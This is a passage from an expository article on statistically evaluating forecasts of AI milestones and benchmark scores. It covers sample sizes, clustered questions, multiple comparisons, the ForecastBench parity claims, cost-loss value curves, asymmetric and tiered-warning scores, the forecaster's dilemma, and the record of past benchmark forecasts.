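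Those figures are based on a fixed disagreement of 15 points whatever the difference in skill, which isn't quite realistic. A forecaster who states the true probability beats the reference by (b − p)² on average, so a larger advantage comes with a larger disagreement and more noise. For such a forecaster, an average advantage of Δ takes at most 6.2/Δ questions to detect, which gives 124 questions for 0.05, 310 for 0.02 and 620 for 0.01. Either way, a few dozen questions can reveal only large differences. In a simulation by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, three agents whose forecasts drew on the true probabilities finished slightly ahead of the market after about 350 questions, with p-values between 0.18 and 0.33.

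Large differences can show up in small samples. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters, its Pros, with a team of the ten best AI bots on 93 shared questions. Its head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability) for the outcome that occurred, averaged over questions. The bots scored −20.0, with a 95% interval from −28.6 to −11.4, so the Pros were clearly ahead. Metaculus could not tell whether the gap was changing, because the intervals for its four quarterly tournaments overlapped. Overlap is a crude test, but even the largest change, from −8.9 to −20.0, has a p-value of about 0.09 when tested directly.

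### Questions that settle together

All the calculations so far except the Diebold–Mariano test treat questions as independent. Questions about AI milestones often aren't, because one strong model can set records on ten benchmarks in a week. A forecaster who expected that model gets ten questions right from one correct prediction.

If questions come in clusters of m, and the score differences within a cluster have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of questions is about

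n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Forty questions in four clusters of ten carry about as much information as seven independent ones if the correlation within each cluster is 0.5. When comparing two forecasters, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their scores on each question, because a release that surprised both equally may hardly affect the comparison.

The cluster bootstrap handles dependence between questions by resampling whole clusters. Suppose we group the 40 questions in the Milestone Set by the last major model release before each one settled, and this gives eight groups of five.

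| Release | Hits | False alarms | Mean Brier advantage over the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −0.08 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The verifier draws eight releases with replacement, takes all five questions from each, calculates the mean and repeats. The mean advantage is still 0.0475, but the mean of each resample depends largely on how often releases 1, 2 and 3 are drawn. The standard error rises from 0.037 to 0.061, so the 40 questions carry about as much information as 15 independent ones. With so few clusters, the bootstrap gives ranges that are somewhat too narrow. Treating the eight release means as eight observations and using the t distribution is safer, and gives an interval from −0.10 to 0.19.

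The right cluster depends on what could affect the outcomes of several questions at once. For benchmark records, this is usually a release. If a maintainer might regrade a benchmark, all the questions about that benchmark and its variants belong in one cluster. If a year of unexpectedly fast progress could push every outcome in the same direction, the cluster is the year. A set that covers two years then has only two clusters, too few for any resampling method to produce a useful error margin. When several groupings are plausible, the verifier should try each and report the widest interval.

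Scorers can also give correlated questions less weight, as Metaculus did with some bot questions in its spring 2026 tournament. Metaculus also compared eight pairs of bots in that tournament. The bots in each pair ran the same model, one with standard reasoning effort and one with higher effort. The higher-effort bot won all eight comparisons. If effort made no difference, the probability of that result would be 1/256, or about 0.004. Metaculus adds that the comparisons aren't fully independent because all the bots answered the same questions, so the true p-value is probably larger.

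### Singling out the best of many

If 20 forecasters have no skill and a verifier tests each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The winner's score is inflated too. Suppose that all 20 are exactly as good as the base rate and that each one's average has the Milestone Set's standard error of 0.037. The best of them will on average appear 0.069 better than the base rate, a skill score of 0.37. That is higher than the 0.25 of the forecaster who did seem to know something. (The figures assume independent errors. Forecasters who answer the same questions tend to err together, which reduces the effect.)

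This is a reason to be cautious about tournament winners. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported in September 2026 that an AI had won the Metaculus Cup against hundreds of entrants, with other AIs in second and fifth place. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

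The cleanest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and test it on another. To compare bots with Pros, Metaculus picks the ten best bots using only questions the Pros didn't answer, then compares the two teams on the questions both answered. A bot that was lucky on the first set therefore gets no advantage on the second.

Without a second set, the verifier can correct the p-values. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which makes even one false positive unlikely but misses many real differences. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × (rank)/m, and accepts that difference and all those ranked before it as real. On average, no more than about 5% of the differences it accepts should be false.

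### The ForecastBench parity tests

ForecastBench is a public case where most of these problems occur together. It tests how well AI systems forecast general questions, such as those about share prices or political events, so its results aren't evidence of how well anyone forecasts AI milestones.

In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gave one-sided bootstrap p-values for the hypothesis that a system is exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is low enough to reject equal accuracy.

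The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* says the institute could not run a paired test, which would detect real differences more easily, because the original superforecaster sample and the latest models have no questions in common. The institute plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would allow a paired test for any system that answers the same questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the results of another single round would also become outdated, since the AI systems keep changing afterwards.

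In August 2026, Dominus tested a different hypothesis, that a forecaster is exactly as accurate as the market price it was shown. It ran one test, with 2,000 resamples, for each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. Before any correction, 437 entries were significantly worse than the price and two were significantly better, Cassi's (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017). The 90 entries that were not significantly worse, including these two, might plausibly have been exactly as accurate as the price. If they all were, luck alone would put 2.5% of them, or about 2.2, significantly ahead.

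The counts given earlier, 442 entries worse and none better, are after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. For one entry alone to count as better, its p-value would have had to be below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001. Dominus's count of zero better entries depends on correcting the two directions separately. In a single pool of two-sided tests, the hundreds of clearly worse entries would have raised the cut-off to about 0.04, and both Cassi and the superforecasters would have passed. Separate correction is the better choice because pooling would allow about 22 false positives (5% of more than 440 accepted differences), all of which could be on the "better" side.

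Dominus also argues that these two entries can be judged without a correction, since other people had named them weeks before the analysis. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less so for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system because it ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and that ranking came from much the same data. Questions that settled after the July post would give a fairer test.

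The superforecasters' result is also fragile because the questions may not be independent. The superforecasters beat the price by 0.0173 Brier points on 57 questions, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. Dominus resampled those questions one at a time, although all 57 came from a single round in July 2024 and some may have depended on the same events. If dependence reduced the effective number of questions from 57 to 46, the interval would include zero.

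Repeated checks create another multiple-comparisons problem. The leaderboard updates every night, so a system slightly worse than the superforecasters has many chances to be ahead on some date. Good Judgment noted that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026 but only one was in April, and called the change noise in a small sample. A verifier can prevent this problem by fixing the comparison date in advance.

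### "No difference detected" and "equal"

A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that there were too few questions to tell them apart, but people often report it as showing equal skill. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) concludes that language models can match or exceed expert forecasters because its system's results on ForecastBench were "statistically indistinguishable" from those of superforecasters. By November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* stated that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top humans on questions like ForecastBench's. The Forecasting Research Institute had been more careful, writing that parity was likely and that the overlapping intervals fitted parity better than a lead for AI.

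To show that two forecasters are equal for practical purposes, the verifier chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter. The verifier then calculates a 90% interval for the difference and claims equality only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

Metaculus's two latest tournaments show why the p-value is a poor guide to how closely the bots match the Pros. In spring 2026, the bots scored −1.25 against the Pros on 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37 and a one-sided p-value of 0.247, or about 0.49 two-sided. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 and a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The summer score is closer to zero but less precise, since the score and p-value together imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8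 in spring.

| Tournament | Bots' score against Pros | Two-sided p-value | 90% interval (approximate) | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.49 | −4.3 to 1.8 | Yes |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.935 | −5.6 to 5.0 | No |

A margin of five points means that one team gives the actual outcome about 5% more probability than the other, as a geometric average. With that margin, the spring data support a claim of equality and the summer data don't, even though the summer gap was smaller. (The margin is an illustration. A real one has to be fixed before the results are known.)

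The same calculation works for ForecastBench's market questions, where Cassi beat the market price by 0.0220 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173. If the errors in these two figures are independent, the 90% interval for the difference runs from Cassi being 0.025 better to 0.016 worse. In its earlier post, the Forecasting Research Institute equated an overall gap of 0.017 with about a year of progress in language models. These results are therefore consistent with Cassi's system being anywhere from most of a year behind the superforecasters to well ahead of them.

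## When a missed milestone costs more than a false alarm

The Brier score penalizes a forecaster equally for giving 10% to a milestone that is reached and for giving 90% to one that isn't. For someone who has to prepare for a dangerous capability, the first error may do many times more harm. A verifier can adjust the score to reflect this difference, but some ways of doing so reward forecasters for stating probabilities they don't believe.

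### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L if the milestone arrived. Taking the precaution costs C whatever happens. Going without it costs L if the milestone arrives and nothing otherwise, which averages pL when the probability is p. The precaution is therefore cheaper when C is less than pL, or when

p > C/L

A company with a cost-loss ratio (C/L) of 0.1 should act on any probability above 10%, rather than wait until the milestone is more likely than not. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists ratios that other researchers have estimated for users of weather forecasts, including 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.03 for raisin growers and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

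L includes only the loss that the precaution would prevent. If an unprepared company would lose $100 million, and security measures costing $10 million would prevent half of that, L is $50 million and the ratio is 0.2.

The rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, that costs and losses can be measured on one scale, and that the user cares only about average expense over many decisions. The last assumption is doubtful for AI milestones. If a single loss would bankrupt a company, the company has reason to act at probabilities below the rule's threshold.

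### Relative value

Relative value measures how much a user saves by following the forecasts, as a share of what perfect forecasts would have saved:

V = (E_C − E_F) / (E_C − E_P)

- E_F is the user's expense when following the forecasts.
- E_C is the expense without forecasts, from always acting or never acting, whichever is cheaper.
- E_P is the expense with perfect forecasts, when the user pays only for precautions that turn out to be needed.

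This is in effect a skill score measured in money instead of forecast errors. For example, a user of the Milestone Set might lose 1 whenever a milestone arrives without precautions and pay 0.1 each time they take precautions. Always acting would cost 40 × 0.1 = 4.0, and never acting would cost 10.0, because ten milestones arrived. With perfect forecasts, the user would have acted only for those ten, at a cost of 10 × 0.1 = 1.0.

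| Rule | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct negatives | Proportion correct | Expense | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act above 50% | 6 | 4 | 4 | 26 | 80% | 5.0 | −0.33 |
| Act above 10% | 9 | 11 | 1 | 19 | 70% | 3.0 | +0.33 |
| Always act | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 4.0 | 0 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 75% | 10.0 | −2.00 |

With the usual threshold of 50%, this user would have done better to ignore the forecasts and take every precaution. Lowering the threshold to 10% would have saved the user a third of what perfect forecasts would have saved, but it would also have lowered the proportion correct by ten percentage points.

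The rule doesn't cover the 20 questions at exactly 10%, where taking precautions and doing without them cost the same on average. Only one of those milestones arrived, so precautions for all 20 would have cost 2.0 to prevent a loss of 1.0.

The result is also uncertain because it depends on that one miss. The value would have been 0.65 if none of the 20 had arrived and zero if two had.

### Value curves

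Relative value depends on the user's cost-loss ratio as well as the forecasts, so a verifier can calculate it for a range of ratios and plot the results as a curve.

| Cost-loss ratio | Act above 50% | Act above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.67 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.70 | −0.33 | −1.67 |

Each rule helps some users and harms others. Richardson found the same pattern in five-day rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A single yes-or-no forecast gave users with a ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but no value to those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users because each could choose a threshold to suit their own ratio.

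Users who take their threshold directly from the cost-loss rule depend on good calibration. In the Milestone Set, only 60% of the milestones given a 70% probability arrived. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.65 would take precautions for all ten and get a value of −0.14. The user could avoid this by choosing the threshold that would have given the highest value on past forecasts, but CAWCR warns that such a threshold may do worse on new forecasts if conditions change or the past sample was small. AI milestones usually have both problems.

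Each curve peaks where the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, here 0.25, and its height there is the Peirce score. The Peirce score therefore measures the forecasts' value only to users whose ratio equals the base rate. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) derives a proper score that is equitable, like the Peirce score, and has the same limitation, because its penalties for misses and false alarms are those of such a user. A company's ratio need not equal the base rate of milestones.

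The Brier skill score, by contrast, equals the overall value of the forecasts to a group of users whose ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as Richardson explains. The Milestone Set's score is 0.25. Half of this group would need a probability above 50% before acting, so the score can make forecasts look almost useless when they would be valuable to someone with a low ratio. For forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, Richardson reports a Brier skill score of 0.06 and a maximum value of around 0.6.

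### Murphy diagrams

A Murphy diagram compares forecasters across all cost-loss ratios without dividing by a reference. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, named it after the meteorologist Allan Murphy. For a user with cost-loss ratio θ, a probability p has the following penalty, called an elementary score:

- θ if p is above θ and the milestone doesn't arrive (a wasted precaution);
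- 1 − θ if p is at or below θ and the milestone arrives (a loss, minus the cost of the precaution that would have prevented it);
- 0 otherwise.

The diagram plots each forecaster's average penalty against θ. The penalty changes linearly between the probabilities the forecasters used, so a verifier needs to calculate only a limited number of points.

Another invented forecaster, W, answers the same 40 questions. W gives 5% to 17 of the milestones, none of which arrives, and 40% to the other 23, ten of which arrive. The table shows the total penalties.

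| Cost-loss ratio | Milestone Set | Forecaster W | Always 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.20 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.35 | 4.0 | 4.55 | 6.5 |
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.65 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average Brier score | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.1875 |

The Milestone Set has the slightly better Brier score, but W is better for users with ratios of 0.1 and 0.2 because it missed no milestones. At a ratio of 0.65, even the constant forecast beats the Milestone Set, whose 70% forecasts were too high.

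Ehm and colleagues show that, subject to minor technical conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no forecasts is a weighted average of these elementary scores. The Brier score weights all cost-loss ratios equally. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster is at least as good on every proper score and for every user of this kind. If the curves cross, as they do here, statistical analysis can't settle the ranking, because it depends on which ratios matter.

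### Winkler's asymmetric scores

Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, objected that the usual proper scores are centred on 50%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster gets the worst expected score when the probability is 50%, even if the base rate is 5% and a forecast of 50% would be very informative. He developed a family of proper scores that can be centred elsewhere. *PredictaBoard* (2025), which evaluates predictions of whether a language model will answer a question correctly, gives the version based on the Brier score:

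- [(1 − c)² − (1 − p)²] / β if the event happens;
- [c² − p²] / β if it doesn't.

Here c is the base rate, and β is c² if p is at or below c and (1 − c)² if p is above it. Higher scores are better. Always stating the base rate scores 0, and a perfect forecaster scores 1. With c = 0.25, the Milestone Set gets these scores:

| Stated probability | Milestone arrives | Milestone doesn't arrive |
|---|---|---|
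| 10% | −3.96 | +0.84 |
| 30% | +0.13 | −0.05 |
| 70% | +0.84 | −0.76 |

Winkler's score averages 0.35 over the 40 questions, compared with a Brier skill score of 0.25. Unlike an ordinary skill score, Winkler's is proper, and it depends less on how common the event is. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) reports that when Winkler scored rain forecasts, his score had a correlation of 0.44 with how often it rained, compared with 0.76 for the skill score and 0.87 for the Brier score.

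Winkler's score penalizes a 10% forecast for a milestone that arrives about five times as heavily as a 70% forecast for one that doesn't, but only because these milestones are uncommon. If 75% of them arrived, the large penalty would apply to a 90% forecast for a milestone that didn't arrive. Benchmark records usually get broken, so for them the score penalizes false alarms most heavily, which may be the opposite of what a cautious user wants.

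The verifier can avoid this by choosing a different c. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) notes that the score stays strictly proper for any constant c between 0 and 1, so c can be the user's cost-loss ratio. On a Murphy diagram, the score weights ratios below c ((1 − c)/c)² times as heavily as those above it, which is 9 times when c is 0.25 and 81 times when c is 0.1. The score for c = 0.1 therefore suits only someone who cares almost entirely about low ratios.

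### Weighting the thresholds that matter

Multiplying the Brier score by ten whenever the milestone arrives encourages forecasters to overstate its probability. A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% would get the best expected score by reporting 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that weighting a proper score by the outcome always creates this kind of incentive, because the best report becomes the forecaster's belief multiplied by the weight and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 100%.

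The weights have to depend on the threshold instead. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score does this:

twCRPS = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score gives each threshold x a weight w(x). With bins, the verifier multiplies each squared difference in the ranked probability score by a weight for that edge. If the edges at 60 and 80 count four times as much as those at 20 and 40, Forecast A scores 1.795 and Forecast B scores 2.25. A's advantage is proportionally smaller than with equal weights because the two forecasts differ only at the lower edges. If only the edges at 60 and 80 count, both score 0.4325.

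The censored likelihood score is a logarithmic alternative. If the outcome falls in the region of interest, the score is the log of the probability forecast for that bin. Otherwise, it is the log of the total probability forecast outside the region. If the region is outcomes of 60 and above, Forecast A gets ln 0.25 for an outcome in bin 4 and ln 0.65 for an outcome in any of the first three bins.

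These scores give more weight to high outcomes, but they don't penalize misses more heavily than false alarms, because the squared error at each edge is still symmetric. *Proper Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts with Asymmetric Loss Functions* (Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini, 2023) addresses unequal penalties for continuous forecasts.

Lerch and colleagues also found that weighting the scores did little to help statistical tests identify the better forecast. If no outcome exceeds a very high threshold, a score that counts only the region above it favours whoever gave that region the least probability. If none of the dangerous capabilities in a set of questions arrives, such a score would therefore reward forecasters who dismissed the danger, whether or not they were right to.

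### FIRM scores for tiered warnings

Many safety policies use levels instead of probabilities. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, designed the Fixed Risk Multicategory (FIRM) score for such cases. The people who run the warning service choose:

- the thresholds between levels;
- a weight w for each threshold;
- a risk parameter α, which sets the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm at α/(1 − α).

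For each threshold, a miss adds αw to the penalty and a false alarm adds (1 − α)w. α corresponds to 1 − C/L in the cost-loss rule.

Suppose a company uses Forecast A to choose between no alert (a score below 60), an alert (60 to under 80) and a high alert (80 or more). It sets α at 0.75, so that a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, and gives the two thresholds weights of 1 and 4. Taggart and colleagues use the same values in an example about heavy rain.

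| Forecast level | Outcome: no alert | Outcome: alert | Outcome: high alert | Expected penalty under Forecast A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 0 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 0.56 |
| Alert | 0.25 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.46 |
| High alert | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.06 |

The expected penalty is always lowest when the company issues the highest level that has a probability above 1 − α, here 25%, of being reached or exceeded. Forecast A gives 35% to a score of 60 or more and 10% to a score of 80 or more, so the company should issue an alert. The outcome was 62.7, so the penalty is zero. If the company had relied on the modal bin, it would have issued no alert and received a penalty of 0.75.

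Other measures can give forecasters stranger incentives. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology has annual targets for its fire weather warnings: a hit rate of at least 70% and a false alarm ratio of at most 40%. Taggart and colleagues, who work there, point out that late in the year, a forecaster whose hit rate is comfortably above target but whose false alarm ratio is too high would do best to warn only when dangerous fire weather is almost certain. Under the Peirce score, if an event occurs 1% of the time, the best strategy is to warn whenever its probability is above 1%, however many false alarms result.

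Splitting the FIRM penalty into misses and false alarms can also reveal differences between forecasts with similar average penalties. Taggart and colleagues compared two sets of rain forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales, one automated and one edited by meteorologists. The average penalties were almost the same, but misses made up 87% of the automated system's penalty and only 49% of the meteorologists'. The meteorologists issued 877 warnings for the next day, about twice as many as the automated system. They missed 178 of the 524 heavy rain events, while the automated system missed 296.

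The score can also reduce the penalty for near misses. The verifier sets a distance, and the penalty grows in proportion to how far the outcome lies beyond the threshold, reaching its full value at that distance. With a distance of ten points, a forecaster who issued no alert before an outcome of 62.7 would receive 27% of the full penalty. This suits harm that increases gradually, but not harm that starts at a fixed threshold.

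Choosing α means judging the consequences of misses and false alarms, and caution doesn't always mean setting it high. According to *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (2024), the Bureau of Meteorology specified that misses and false alarms should count equally in its heatwave forecasts, so α is 0.5.

### Should forecasters lean towards caution?

CAWCR suggests that forecasters may be justified in deliberately predicting a rare event too often when a miss has very serious consequences, as with fog at airports. It adds that the hit rate may then be a more useful measure than a score based on squared errors.

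The objection is that costs belong in the decision, and the forecaster should report only how likely the event is. Suppose the forecaster of the Milestone Set raises every 10% forecast to 25% to be safe. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2 would have spent 5.0 by following the original forecasts. With the inflated ones, this user takes all 40 precautions and spends 8.0, the same as with no forecasts. Users can't correct for the exaggeration unless they know about it. If they have already lowered their own threshold to allow for costly misses, they count the same cost twice.

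This is a sound objection to inflated probabilities and to ranking forecasters by hit rate, but it doesn't apply to proper asymmetric scores. Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005) defines proper scores generally enough to include asymmetric ones. Under the elementary score for a ratio of 0.2, a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for reporting 10% and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for reporting 25%. The asymmetry changes how much each error counts when the verifier compares forecasters, but exaggerating still doesn't improve a forecaster's expected score.

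A score for a single ratio isn't strictly proper. With a ratio of 0.2, the forecaster gets the same penalty for reporting 1%, 10% or 19%, so the score doesn't reward precision within that range. Winkler's score avoids this because it covers every ratio, while giving some more weight than others.

Choosing a warning level requires weighing missed milestones against false alarms. Forecasters should therefore publish their probabilities alongside any warning and state the α used to set it, so that users who weigh these errors differently can apply their own threshold.

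### The forecaster's dilemma

People often wait until an event has happened to ask whether anyone predicted it. If forecasts are judged only on disasters that occurred, forecasters can score well by always predicting disaster, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma.

A simulation of 10,000 outcomes demonstrated this. An ideal forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. An "extremist" had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast, where the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. Over all the outcomes, the average error was 0.64 for the ideal forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist looked better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.35 for the ideal forecaster.

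The same thing happened with real forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. The model that scored best over all quarters scored worse than a simpler one when Lerch and colleagues counted only the quarters with very low growth. For inflation, counting only the extreme quarters made all four models look better at forecasting a year ahead than at forecasting the current quarter, which is hardly believable. The effect is weaker when outcomes are highly predictable, because a good forecaster then also forecasts the extremes accurately.

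*Forecaster's Dilemma* applies directly to lists of AI milestones that surprised the experts. In the Milestone Set, the forecaster gave 10% to 20 questions and 30% to ten, and so expected five of those 30 milestones to arrive. Four did, one given 10% and three given 30%. A list of only those four would make the forecaster seem to badly underestimate AI progress, but the 30 forecasts together were, if anything, slightly too high.

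Such a list also favours anyone who predicts that everything will happen. Someone who gave 90% to all 40 questions would have a Brier score of 0.01 on the ten milestones that arrived, far better than the forecaster's 0.28. Over all 40 questions, that person would score 0.61, against the forecaster's 0.14. A list of failed predictions instead favours people who always expect slow progress.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) likewise warns that sorting forecasts by outcome makes even calibrated ones look biased. Sorting them by stated probability, as in a reliability diagram, avoids this problem and can show whether experts underestimate AI. A list of surprises can still show what the forecasters overlooked, but not how often they were wrong.

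### Who pays for misses and false alarms

When a capability threshold triggers safeguards, the people who pay for them may not be the ones who would suffer the loss. Suppose that safeguards cost an AI developer $10 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, of which $20 million would fall on the developer and the rest on the public. The cost-loss ratio is 0.1 for everyone together but 0.5 for the developer alone. If the probability of reaching the threshold is 35%, the developer saves money on average by waiting, although acting would be much cheaper overall. A more accurate forecast might not resolve this disagreement, because it comes from how the loss is divided. Many real forecasts fall between 10% and 50%, including the 30% to 40% medians quoted earlier for two of OpenAI's risk levels.

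False alarms also affect more than the developer's budget. Customers may wait longer for a model or lose access to features they would have used safely. Repeated false alarms can make people less willing to respond to later warnings. Taggart and colleagues cite research suggesting that this effect is only moderate, and that including clearly explained probabilities builds trust more than false alarms undermine it.

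The two ratios also rank the forecasters differently. At 0.1, the penalty is 1.3 for Forecaster W and 2.0 for the Milestone Set, so anyone acting for the public should prefer W. At 0.5, the penalties are 5.0 and 4.0, so the developer should prefer the forecaster of the Milestone Set. If the developer chooses which forecaster to consult or which score to publish, the choice that fits its own costs can be wrong for everyone else. A verifier should therefore report results for several cost-loss ratios and say whose costs each one represents.

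For the most serious risks, the ratio may be so low that the forecasts make no difference. At a ratio of 0.02, every forecast in the Milestone Set justifies acting, so the user takes all 40 precautions and the relative value is zero. Forecasts could help this user only by identifying milestones with less than a 2% chance of arriving. Showing with 95% confidence that a group of such milestones had an average chance below 2% would take about 150 independent questions, even if none of the milestones arrived.

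## The record on AI benchmark scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of free-response problems from mathematics contests. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected a score of 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many of them had thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely.

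The forecasting platform, Hypermind, may have contributed to the miss. A participant who commented on *AI Forecasting One Year In* complained that it limited how wide a forecast could be, which would make intervals too narrow. But the same participant was 90% sure that a score of 50.3% would have been above their 95th percentile even without the limit.

The next year's results were less one-sided. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, scored forecasts made in the summer of 2022 for MATH and for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The actual MMLU score, 86.4%, was far outside Hypermind's distribution but at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's own. The actual MATH score, 69.6%, was at his 41st percentile, so he had slightly overestimated progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites both percentiles as evidence that forecasters had underestimated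 progress again, which is wrong for MATH. The crowd forecast displayed on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was also too high, with a median of 76.3% and a lower quartile of 70.7%.

Two outcomes are too few to rank anyone, so Steinhardt also checked the reasons he had published with his forecasts. He had thought a 14-point gain on MATH was easy to imagine, and the actual gain was 18 points. Most of the improvements he had listed happened, but he had forgotten that larger models would also be trained on more data. A check like this can reveal a forecast that was right by accident, but it doesn't produce a score.

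### What the tournament's probabilities mean

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a larger test. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. It began in June 2022, and participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and debate, designed to reward accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled.

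The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to four AI outcomes. QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
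| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The institute describes these figures in its post as probabilities of "the achieved outcomes". That could mean the chance of a score within some range around the result (a bin probability) or the chance of that result or a better one (a tail probability), so the figures can't safely go straight into a scoring formula.

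The tail reading is more natural because participants seem to have forecast the benchmark scores as percentiles. Steinhardt's plots of their final forecasts for 2024 show medians and 95th percentiles, which are enough to estimate a tail probability. To get a bin probability, someone would have to define the bins afterwards.

The numbers fit both readings. The experts' median for MATH was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. Linear interpolation between these points gives a 21.4% chance of reaching about 89.5%, so the tail reading implies an outcome near 90%. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus forecasters for the record by the start of 2025. That question resolved at 94.8%, a score the same interpolation gives only about a 6% chance of reaching. The tournament may have used an earlier date or different rules, or averaged the participants'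 separate probabilities. But a bin about seven points wide would also have a probability of 21.4%.

A verifier therefore needs the definition from the institute's full report before scoring anything, because the calculations differ.

If these are bin probabilities, the log score applies. Over the four outcomes, the superforecasters average −2.60 and the experts −1.55, so the geometric mean of the probabilities the experts gave the outcomes was about 2.8 times the superforecasters'. Whether either group did better than assigning equal probabilities depends on the number of bins. Equal probabilities score −1.61 with five bins and −2.30 with ten, so the experts would do slightly better than equal probabilities if there were five bins, and the superforecasters would do worse even if there were ten.

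If these figures are tail probabilities, the log score would be badly misleading, because the threshold is set at the actual outcome. Someone who predicted a score of 100% on every benchmark would have given every result a tail probability of 1 and would get a perfect log score. The right tool is the probability integral transform, which for a benchmark score is one minus the tail probability. A calibrated forecaster's tail probabilities average 50% over many questions, so the superforecasters' 9.7% should be compared with 50%, not 100%.

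Under this reading, a verifier should also leave out the olympiad question. It asked for the year an AI would win gold, so it could resolve by mid-2025 only if an AI won early. The same bias affects a tournament question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

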